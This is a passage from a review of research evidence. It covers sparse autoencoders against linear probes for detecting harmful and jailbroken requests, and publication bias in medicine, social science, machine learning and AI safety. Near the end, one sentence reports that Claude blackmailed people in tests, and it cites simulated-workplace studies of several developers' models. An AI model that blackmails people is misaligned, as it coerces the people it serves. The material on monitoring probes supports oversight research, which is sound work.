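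Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be more robust. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. The SAEs did not help on average in any of these conditions.

They also tested eight datasets on texts that differed from the training data, and again the SAEs often did worse than an ordinary linear method. One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room" and scored 0.99 on English sentences, but it scored 0.64 on French translations because it was never active on the French phrase. Its label was correct for the texts people had looked at.

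These results conflicted with an October 2024 report in which Anthropic researchers found that SAE features slightly outperformed a baseline at detecting prompts related to the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the dataset, so they could not repeat the experiment exactly, and the SAE may really have been better on that one task. But they found another possible explanation. The Anthropic team had used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a step that works well for SAE features and poorly for raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their own SAE detectors this advantage, the share of datasets on which the detectors beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline also used the whole prompt, with a method that suited it.

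Kantamneni and colleagues also report an inconclusive result. They compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found slightly better detection with newer ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is not evidence that SAEs had stopped improving.

### Google DeepMind tests SAEs on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, posted *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, whether or not the model refuses them.

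The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples, some of which carried one of four jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless examples contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters, so a detector that only looked for alarming words would fail on them.

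The team expected a detector built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar examples best, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations did better, scoring 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. An SAE detector with about 20 features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

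Smith and colleagues then checked whether their comparison had been unfair to the SAEs. They had trained the original SAEs without any real chat conversations, so they fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with using the original activations, this lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar examples and 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed.

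The researchers also compared several ways of fine-tuning the SAEs and mostly found no significant differences. They suggested that their set-up might be too noisy and that a larger dataset could reveal a difference. The report therefore contains a clear negative result about SAEs compared with probes and an inconclusive one about how best to train SAEs.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, one of the best features for spotting harmful requests actually detected question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could score well without learning anything about harm. Without this discovery, the team might have published an invalid study. Removing such patterns probably helped the linear probe as well, which made the later comparison slightly less favourable to the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had also used SAEs to find similar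 flaws in datasets, including one in which AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space, but they showed that a linear method could reveal these flaws too.

The probe scored almost perfectly, so an SAE could at best have tied with it, which limits what the test can show. Smith and colleagues would have found a score slightly below the probe's encouraging, but the SAEs did much worse than that. The result was also good news about linear probes, which need little enough compute to monitor a model in everyday use.

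After this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to other projects, such as comparing the internals of related models and studying models trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues said their own experiment would not have been enough for this decision. They also cited the two earlier studies, an unsuccessful attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes anywhere. They wrote that SAEs were still useful for some purposes, but speculated that the field had put too much into them.

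### What the experiment was evidence against

Sam Marks, who had used SAE features in his research to remove bias from classifiers, raised the most useful objection in the discussion of the post. He argued that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find a model's concepts, because even a perfect SAE, with a clean feature for every concept, might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar examples. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. He thought the result was worth knowing, but that it counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs.

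Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this in their post, writing that they were now less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Their result might mean that the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or that the model has no such concept and the probe combines dozens of weaker clues. In the second case, the SAE would be working correctly but would still be the wrong tool for this task.

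The objection makes this experiment weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs, but it has much less effect on the practical conclusion. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has a few thousand labelled examples should use a linear probe, whichever explanation is right.

Marks also thought that researchers had chosen tasks on which interpretability had little chance of helping. In the same exchange, a respondent accepted that the choice of tasks could be better but pointed out that there had been few successes, and argued that finding a use for SAEs should not be so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. This argument is reasonable when many people have looked for successes and would have published them, but it would be much weaker if only a handful of tasks had been tried.

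Another comment distinguished tasks with labelled examples from tasks without them. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, but an SAE does not, so an SAE might help researchers find a problem that nobody has anticipated, or one for which nobody can collect clean examples. None of the three studies tested this thoroughly.

### A reply to AxBench in 2026

Wu and colleagues published their data and scoring rules, so other researchers could change one part of the experiment at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen did this with better-labelled features in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the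 model's output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each of 11 websites.

Steering with features from several of the websites scored close to LoRA on AxBench. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the larger Gemma model, where Wu and colleagues had recorded less than 0.2 for SAEs. Prompting was still clearly better. Some of the steered answers also show why a high score need not make the method useful. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. With the "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

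Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels and got low scores similar to those in AxBench. They therefore confirmed the original measurement but disputed its explanation. SAEs steer badly when someone picks a feature by its automatic label, but much better when someone picks it carefully.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. LoRA's score came from AxBench, and LoRA was not run on the new labels, which are mostly simple and popular topics. Prompting scored higher on these labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. The new test also kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench drew its concepts from the whole list. A fair test would run every method on the same new concepts.

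The two papers disagree about how AxBench set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one value for all features, while Wu and colleagues describe choosing a value for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, the use of a single value can't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen could not get SAE steering to work well on a Llama model, so their result may not extend beyond Gemma. Their method also needs labelled posts, which removes some of the advantage of SAEs, since they are supposed to work without labels.

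### When the measuring tool is at fault

A second paper from May 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examines whether researchers can tell a good SAE from a bad one. It checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and found that two of them should not be used to judge SAEs.

For both measures, researchers switch off features and observe the effect. For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), they train a detector on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), they switch off the features linked to one profession and check whether only the detector for that profession becomes less accurate.

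A sound measure should give higher scores as an SAE trains. When Chanin switched off 500 features at a time, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. At the standard setting of 10 features, SCR scores fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin also used artificial data with known concepts so he could include a perfect SAE in the comparison. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 imperfect SAEs had higher SCR scores than the perfect one, and TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true concepts.

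He also measured how much the scores vary by chance, by running each test five times on the same SAE. From this he calculated the smallest reliable difference, the gap between two scores that chance variation in the test would produce less than 5% of the time. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, the multiplier for a 95% test is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so

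$$\text{smallest reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094 and $s$ was 0.021. The smallest reliable difference is therefore $3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$, almost as large as the score itself. Suppose a researcher tests a new SAE once and it scores 0.150. The gap of 0.056 could easily be chance, even though a 60% improvement would look impressive in a paper. The result also wouldn't justify claiming that the new SAE is no better.

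The best measure in the suite, detection with five features, was far more precise. Its $s$ was 0.002 and its smallest reliable difference was 0.008, so the difference between scores of 0.800 and 0.810 would be reliable. This measure uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had gathered for their negative result, so a test that SAEs did badly on became the suite's most dependable way of telling whether new SAEs are better.

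Even this measure covers only part of what an SAE does. When Chanin scrambled an SAE's decoder, the SAE's detection score stayed at 0.881, because detection uses only the encoder. Steering depends on the decoder, so an SAE can do well at detection and badly at steering. This happened in AxBench, where better feature selection improved detection but not steering.

The smallest reliable difference also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. On SCR at the standard setting, a different variant came out best each time. Researchers who trained each variant only once could therefore have reported different winners. Some published claims about which SAE design is better may rest on such single-run comparisons. These comparisons provide little evidence in either direction, so they are not negative results about the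 designs.

Chanin's audit is limited because most of it uses one small Gemma model, and real concepts may be less tidy than his artificial ones. At the standard setting, SCR correlated positively (+0.65) with how well an SAE had recovered the true concepts, although the correlation varied widely when he changed the artificial data. The finding that both measures can fall during training does not depend on the artificial data, because it comes from SAEs for a real model.

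### Whether the field converged

Researchers largely agree that where labelled examples are available, linear probes usually detect a concept better than existing SAEs do, and prompting steers a model better. Chanin starts from the premise that these simpler methods work better. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, accept that prompting works better and write that the early optimism about SAEs has faded.

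This agreement seems justified. The gaps were large, appeared on several tasks and remained after attempts to improve the SAEs' performance. Smith and colleagues had also built the tools that did badly, so they had reason to hope for a better result. But the three studies aren't fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the 113-dataset study and the DeepMind report, and all three studies relied mainly on Gemma models and on SAEs that DeepMind had trained. The check on a Llama model helps, but a weakness specific to Gemma Scope could still have affected most of the results. Outsiders also can't fully repeat the DeepMind experiment, because part of its test data came from an internal dataset.

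There is much less agreement on whether SAEs deserve further work, and research on them has continued. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its earlier collection. Six of the eight people who had announced the lower priority for SAEs co-wrote its technical paper, which fits their plan to keep SAEs as one tool among several. In early 2026, Chanin and a co-author published the artificial data he used in his audit, and another group published a study that, according to Chanin, found that random features matched trained SAEs on several measures. His own random version did clearly worse than a trained SAE on all six SAEBench measures, so it is still unclear whether random features can match trained SAEs.

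These publications show that academics and independent researchers kept working on SAEs. They are little evidence of how much effort the large companies now put into SAEs, because companies don't have to publish their research priorities.

Continuing this research does not contradict the negative results. DeepMind's team had to decide how to use its own time, and it could reasonably move on without proof that SAEs are useless. Another group with an idea for a better SAE could reasonably continue, particularly if it works on the weaknesses that the 2025 studies exposed. DeepMind's decision adds no evidence beyond the experiments behind it. If another laboratory drops SAEs because DeepMind did, that adds no evidence either.

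The evidence does not yet support the stronger conclusion that SAEs don't help find unexpected problems. They exposed the question marks in DeepMind's data, although simpler methods might have done so too. To find out, someone could hide faults in several models and ask teams to find them within a fixed time, giving some teams SAEs and others only the simpler tools. Marks and others have run a game of this kind, and a commenter on the DeepMind post reported that a plain search of the training data was a strong baseline. A larger version, with enough teams to detect a worthwhile difference, would test SAEs on the task their defenders now think they do best.

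## How publication bias hides methods that failed

Google DeepMind's researchers found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and they published the result. If they had not, the published evidence on sparse autoencoders would have looked more favourable. Selective publication can make a useless method look proven even when every published experiment is honest and correctly analysed.

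In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem", after the place where unpublished studies end up. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck and file drawers contain the other 95%.

### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose 20 teams separately test the same useless safety method, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a success by luck. The chance that at least one team sees a success is

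$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. (With the usual 2.5% chance of an apparent improvement, it would be 40%.) If the lucky team publishes and the others move on to new ideas, readers will find one successful test and no failures.

A published success is weaker evidence when more teams tried the method without reporting their results, but the paper could be identical either way. Suppose a reader thinks a new method has a 10% chance of working, and a test detects a working method 80% of the time but also passes 5% of methods that don't work. If she knows that only one team tried the method, a success should raise her estimate to 64%, because a success is 16 times as likely when the method works. If 20 teams tried it and she learns only that at least one succeeded, her estimate should rise to just 15%, because at least one team would probably have succeeded even if the method didn't work.

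The same thing happens when teams test many different methods. Suppose they test 100 methods, 10 of which work, and publish only the positive results. The table shows the average outcome at two levels of statistical power.

| | Power of 80% | Power of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Working methods with a published success | 8 | 3 |
| Useless methods with a published success | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of published successes that are false | 36% | 60% |
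| Useless methods with an unpublished failure | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Working methods with an unpublished failure | 2 | 7 |

Low statistical power removes most of the true successes without adding false ones, so the false ones make up a larger share of what readers see. It also causes seven working methods to be counted among the failures.

Publishing the failures would not remove the 4.5 false successes, but readers would know that 100 tests had produced about 12 successes and that about five would be expected from luck alone. It would also make replication more useful to them. If another team repeats each of the 12.5 successes at 80% power, about 6.4 working methods and 0.2 useless ones will pass again. Readers can drop most of the false claims if the team publishes all of its results, but if it publishes only the confirmations, about six of the original claims remain in the literature with no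 published evidence against them, and most of those are false.

Selective publication also exaggerates real effects. In the invented experiment on refusal training, the true improvement is 5 percentage points, but with 400 requests per version, a measured improvement has to reach about 5.3 points to be statistically significant. A researcher therefore gets a significant result only if chance inflates her estimate. If many researchers ran this experiment and published only significant improvements, the average published gain would be about 7.3 points, nearly 50% larger than the true one.

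A single team can create the same bias even if it publishes every paper it writes. If it tests ten equally good variants of a method and reports only the best result, luck alone will make that result about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average. In a test of 400 requests where every variant's true rate of harmful answers is 20%, the reported rate would be about 3 percentage points too low.

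### Where failed results disappear

A researcher whose method fails may never write up the result, or may write it up but not submit it. If she submits it, reviewers may reject it. She may also publish the study but emphasise a better-looking outcome, so readers mistake the failure for a success. This last problem is the hardest to notice because the study does appear in the literature.

Measuring these losses requires a list of all the studies researchers began, whatever they found. Such lists are rare, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one. It requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse the data, and report the results of that analysis.

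*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, three were published as such, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a way that the researchers judged to convey a positive result. As a result, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

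In all 11 recast trials, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

Turner and colleagues also calculated the average effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all the trials and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave 0.37, so the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the increase and the way the journals reported the remaining trials accounts for roughly 0.04. A rule that required companies to publish every trial, but let them choose which outcome to emphasise, would have left a substantial part of the problem in place.

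The drugs beat placebo in the full data, so the effect was real but smaller than it appeared in the published trials. The quality of the unpublished trials is hard to judge from outside, but small size does not explain why they went unpublished. The typical unpublished trial had 146 patients, and the typical published one had 153. The study could not show whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them.

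The gap has since narrowed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
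| Other trials published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials not published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The later paper counts the older trials slightly differently, with 4 of 37 published accurately. The two negative trials that were presented as positive appeared in one article, which pooled their data and handled patients who dropped out differently than planned. Five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. When the researchers counted a narrower range of doses, the average effect in the journals matched the FDA's, so any remaining exaggeration is uncertain. The researchers think new rules, including compulsory trial registration, played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

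### Most null results never become manuscripts

Drug companies have money at stake in their trials, so they may not behave as other researchers do. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, studied academics who mostly had no product to sell. They followed 221 experiments from TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose experiments that can be run within a survey, and if a proposal passes peer review, TESS runs the experiment on a representative sample of American adults.

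Franco and colleagues wanted to compare results of the same quality, so they used TESS experiments, which had all passed the same review before anybody knew their results. This design deals with the objection that failed studies go unpublished because they are bad.

*Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary from the science editors' association EASE, reports that about half of the experiments were eventually published. About 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with only 20% of those with null results (no statistically significant effect).

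Most of that gap opened before any editor was involved. Researchers wrote up nearly all of the strong results but only about a third of the null ones. Of the results they wrote up, roughly 60% of each kind were published. Editors may still have contributed to the gap, because researchers probably write up the null results they think have the best chance of publication. They may also have learned from earlier rejections not to try.

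Some of these null results may have been inconclusive, but leaving them unpublished is still a loss. Several inconclusive experiments can give a clear answer when combined, but only if the less favourable ones are included. TESS experiments are not a random sample of social science, although Franco and colleagues thought publication bias was unlikely to be milder elsewhere.

### Weak baselines in machine learning

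Machine learning has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so measuring its publication bias requires more guesswork. The most detailed attempt concerns programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure or temperature change through space and time. Standard programs can be slow, so many researchers have tried to train neural networks to solve the equations faster.

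McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluid flow, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was faster, four that it was slower, and two that the results were similar or mixed.

They then checked whether the winning comparisons were fair, using two rules. First, the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so timing a rough neural network against a standard program set to high precision is misleading. Second, the standard method must be an efficient one for the equation in question. Of the 76 articles, 60 broke at least one of these rules, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The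 fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One network had been reported as 12 times faster than its baseline but was between 35 and 500 times slower than a stronger baseline. Another network's speedup fell from 1,000 times to seven times, which is still useful. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole literature.

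A weak baseline hides failure effectively because a method that would have lost to a stronger baseline appears in the literature as a success. This can happen without anyone suppressing results or knowing that the comparison was unfair.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for selective reporting, using a second group of articles for comparison. This was a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular design known to be much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. They assumed that the researchers knew their networks were slower. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, both groups should have mentioned it about equally often. But 80% of the 76 articles that reported outperforming a standard method compared speed with a standard method in the abstract, while only 8% of the 60 articles in the second group did. Only 12% of the second group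 made the comparison anywhere in the article.

Some of that gap may be innocent. If everybody in the field already knows that a design is slow, a researcher may see no need to say so, and most readers would not be misled. McGreivy and Hakim accept that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof. They also judged the baselines themselves, and their first searches for articles were informal. But whatever the researchers' motives, the reruns show that a reader who trusted some of the field's best-known articles would have chosen the slower method.

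### Private tests on a shared leaderboard

A shared benchmark removes some of this freedom, because nobody can choose a weak baseline or an easy test. But people can still choose which scores to publish. A dispute over Chatbot Arena shows how this can happen.

Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

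$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and published a score for only the one they chose to release. It identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then released one model publicly, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

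To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the highest of many scores benefits from noise.

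The size of the benefit is still disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena's own simulation gives about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The two scores for the identical copies had intervals of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. With that much error, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. More votes per variant would bring these figures closer to LMArena's.

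The simulations also measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note written in support of LMArena, points out that Singh and colleagues' simulation combines the effects of luck and of real differences in quality between variants. Helping a developer find its best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark. The effect of luck also shrinks once the model is public and new users vote on it. If a variant's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will roughly halve the excess.

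LMArena seems to be right that private testing distorts the final rankings less than the largest figures suggest. But fresh votes correct only the published model's score and don't reveal how the other 26 performed. On his blog, Simon Willison called LMArena's first reply disappointing because the withheld scores could have helped the public judge how well companies are building useful models. Researchers may lose more. Singh and colleagues write that variants of a model typically differ in their final stage of training. The variants' scores would therefore nearly amount to a comparison of training methods on the same base model, including methods that did not help, which the usual leaderboard lacks.

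The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the companies that submit models.

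Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September still let developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, but LMArena would mark a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. The new votes help correct a score that was high by chance, but the scores of unreleased variants can remain unpublished.

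A safety benchmark with the same rules would have the same weakness. A developer could try 27 safety filters, publish the best score and never mention the 26 that did worse. Everyone who ran the benchmark on the released model would confirm the published score.

### What other fields can establish about AI safety

These studies show that researchers in very different fields leave out unfavourable results, that this can happen without a commercial motive, and that the effect can be large. None of them measured publication bias in AI safety, so they don't provide a rate for it. Four out of five null results at TESS went unpublished, for instance, but the share of failed safety methods that go unpublished could be higher or lower.

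There are reasons to expect publication bias to be worse in AI safety than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, so a company can run only a few and can't easily hide them. A researcher with a small model can try a dozen training methods in a week without having to tell anyone how many. The best-of-ten problem is therefore likely to be more common, even if each hidden experiment is less valuable.

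Safety researchers can publish without an editor's permission. Google DeepMind's team posted its sparse autoencoder results on a forum, which takes much less work than writing a journal article. Forum posts should help with results that journals would reject. The TESS figures suggest that they may not help with most other unpublished results, because a post still takes time to write and social scientists had usually given up on their null results before writing anything.

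Failures that become public are probably not typical either. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing negative results in machine learning. They distinguish failures of established methods from failures of new ones, and think the former are easier to publish. Sparse autoencoders fit this pattern, since hundreds of people had a reason to read that a popular tool had performed worse than a simple one. If a researcher invents a filter that turns out to be useless, nobody already has a reason to read about it. Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers waste a great deal of labour and computing power repeating such unpublished failures, but they do not measure how much.

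Publication bias can also make AI models look more dangerous than they are. For researchers who study misbehaviour, deception is the interesting finding and good behaviour is the null result. If 20 teams look for deception and only the one that finds it publishes, readers will overestimate how common it is. The same selection could therefore lead readers to overestimate both how well safety methods work and how badly models behave, and these errors do not cancel out because they concern different questions.

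A direct measurement would need something like the TESS list. An organisation that funds safety research could follow up every project it supported in a given year and record whether the method worked and whether the project appeared in public. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents as safety researchers already has such a record in the agents' shared forum, so Chen and colleagues know how many methods the agents tried. Readers of ordinary papers see the successful methods but don't know how many were tried.

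### AI systems that learn from the published record

AI systems now help to choose research ideas, and much of what they know about science comes from published work. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that these systems will inherit publication bias and make it worse. The paper defines a "null result gap", $\Delta$, as the share of hypotheses in the literature that are presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate:

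$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as successful}) - P(\text{true or replicates})$$

For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% for the first share and 36% for the second, from a project that repeated 100 published studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. In the example of 100 safety methods, every published result is a success, so the gap equals the share of those successes that are false, which is 0.36 at 80% power and 0.60 at 30% power.

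Chauhan then describes three steps at which an AI research system could widen the gap. A search for evidence about a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it. A language model may turn mixed evidence into a confident summary. An automated reviewer may prefer confident, novel claims when deciding which ideas go forward. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 2.18.

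That figure illustrates how modest biases could compound. Chauhan chose the multipliers with related research in mind and did not measure them in any AI research system. Multiplying the gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22. A difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, and Chauhan presents the result only as an index. Some of the claims that failed to replicate may still be true, so the 36% estimate may be too low.

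The basic argument is more convincing than the arithmetic. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the claim that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early studies supported the claim, but a large replication by several laboratories found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early studies could recommend the idea as a promising basis for new treatments. A better search would solve the problem in this case because the failed replication is public, but it couldn't find failures that nobody recorded.

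Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. In the past, finding out whether somebody had already tried an idea could take more work than trying it again, so there was little point in publishing every failure. A language model can search thousands of such reports quickly, so they are now more useful. Lee cites a study in which training on failed chemical reactions improved a model's predictions, but warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than none, because a model that cannot distinguish a sound negative result from a badly run experiment might learn to avoid good ideas.

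Both papers leave their main claim untested, and Lee proposes a way to test it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show a language model only what was known at the start of each, and ask it to estimate the chance of success. If the model has inherited the bias, it should be too optimistic about the trials that failed. In a second experiment, researchers would give the model records of related trials that succeeded, related trials that failed, or both. Lee expects the model to predict worse with only the successes than with no records.

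A similar experiment is possible in AI safety. The agents in Anthropic's study relied on the research literature, which omits methods that other people tried and abandoned without publishing. Researchers could give one group of agents the published papers and another group the same papers plus a log of failed methods, then compare how much computing time each group uses before it finds a method that works.

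## Why results are withheld and when that is justified

A log of failed methods can exist only if the people who ran the experiments agree to share their results. They often have reasons not to, some of them good.

### What individual researchers fear

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the publisher Springer Nature asked researchers around the world about null results. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) report the answers of 11,069 people in *The state of null results*. The survey counted any outcome that did not confirm the hypothesis as a null result, so it covers inconclusive results as well as negative ones.

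Of those who answered, 85% thought it important to share such results. Among the 7,057 who had some of their own, 68% had shared them in some form or tried to, and 30% had submitted them to a journal. About a third had told individual colleagues, and about a third had presented them at a conference. Only 6% had posted a preprint, the form AI researchers use most.

Another question went to 1,489 people who had null results and valued sharing them but had never tried to. Most expected journals to reject the work, and 52% didn't know which journal to send it to. Only 4% doubted that sharing was useful. People who had tried to share theirs reported less trouble than this group expected.

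| | Concern of the 1,489 who had not tried | Reported by those who had |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by journals | 69% | 37% of 2,119 who submitted |
| Fewer citations | 35% | 5% of 1,228 who published |
| A poor opinion among peers | 21% | 8% (still only a worry) |
| Embarrassment or a sense of failure | 16% | 7% |
| Harm to their career | 13% | 6% |

Of the 1,228 who published, 72% reported some benefit and 20% some negative outcome. More thought the paper had helped their career (20%) than hurt it.

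The fears have some basis. People probably submit the null results they feel surest of, and the 1,228 are those whose papers journals accepted. One Danish researcher needed two years and a dozen journals to publish a paper, and had to make it sound less negative. An American physicist lost a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. Such a loss may end a doctoral student's career, though a professor can recover from it.

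Springer Nature also has a financial interest in the findings, because it sells journal publishing and its recommendations include more money for publication fees. It recruited respondents mainly from its own readers and mailing lists, few of them worked in industry, and computer science is not among the ten fields it compares. The figures are also inconsistent. According to the white paper, 53% of respondents had produced null results, which would be about 5,900 people, not the reported 7,057. The survey is a good source of reasons why researchers withhold results, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do so in AI safety.

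AI safety researchers can avoid the most common fear about publishing negative results by posting them on a forum, but a post may do little to help someone get hired if their next employer judges candidates by how many papers they have published.

### Why companies hold results back

Companies compete on safety. *on closed door ai safety research* suggests that a company might keep a good safety method to itself to attract cautious customers, or to be ahead if regulation tightens. It cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

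Competition is a much better reason to hide a success than a failure, because a report of a failed method only saves a competitor the cost of trying it. Still, the company that publishes gets none of that saving. If two companies would each spend $2 million on the same method that doesn't work, the first to publish saves the other company $2 million and gets nothing back. Both would be better off if both shared their failures, but each does best by reading the other's and hiding its own.

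A report can also reveal confidential designs. Anthropic gave staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, but told its own staff not to discuss model architectures with them. A company can usually protect a design by cutting a few paragraphs, so this risk justifies editing a report but not withholding it entirely.

Whoever publishes a negative result risks bad publicity. One reader of the forum post complained that the press had vilified Claude after Anthropic disclosed that the model would blackmail people in tests. Shared tests reduce this risk. Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces for their 2026 study, so no developer had to be the only one with an embarrassing result.

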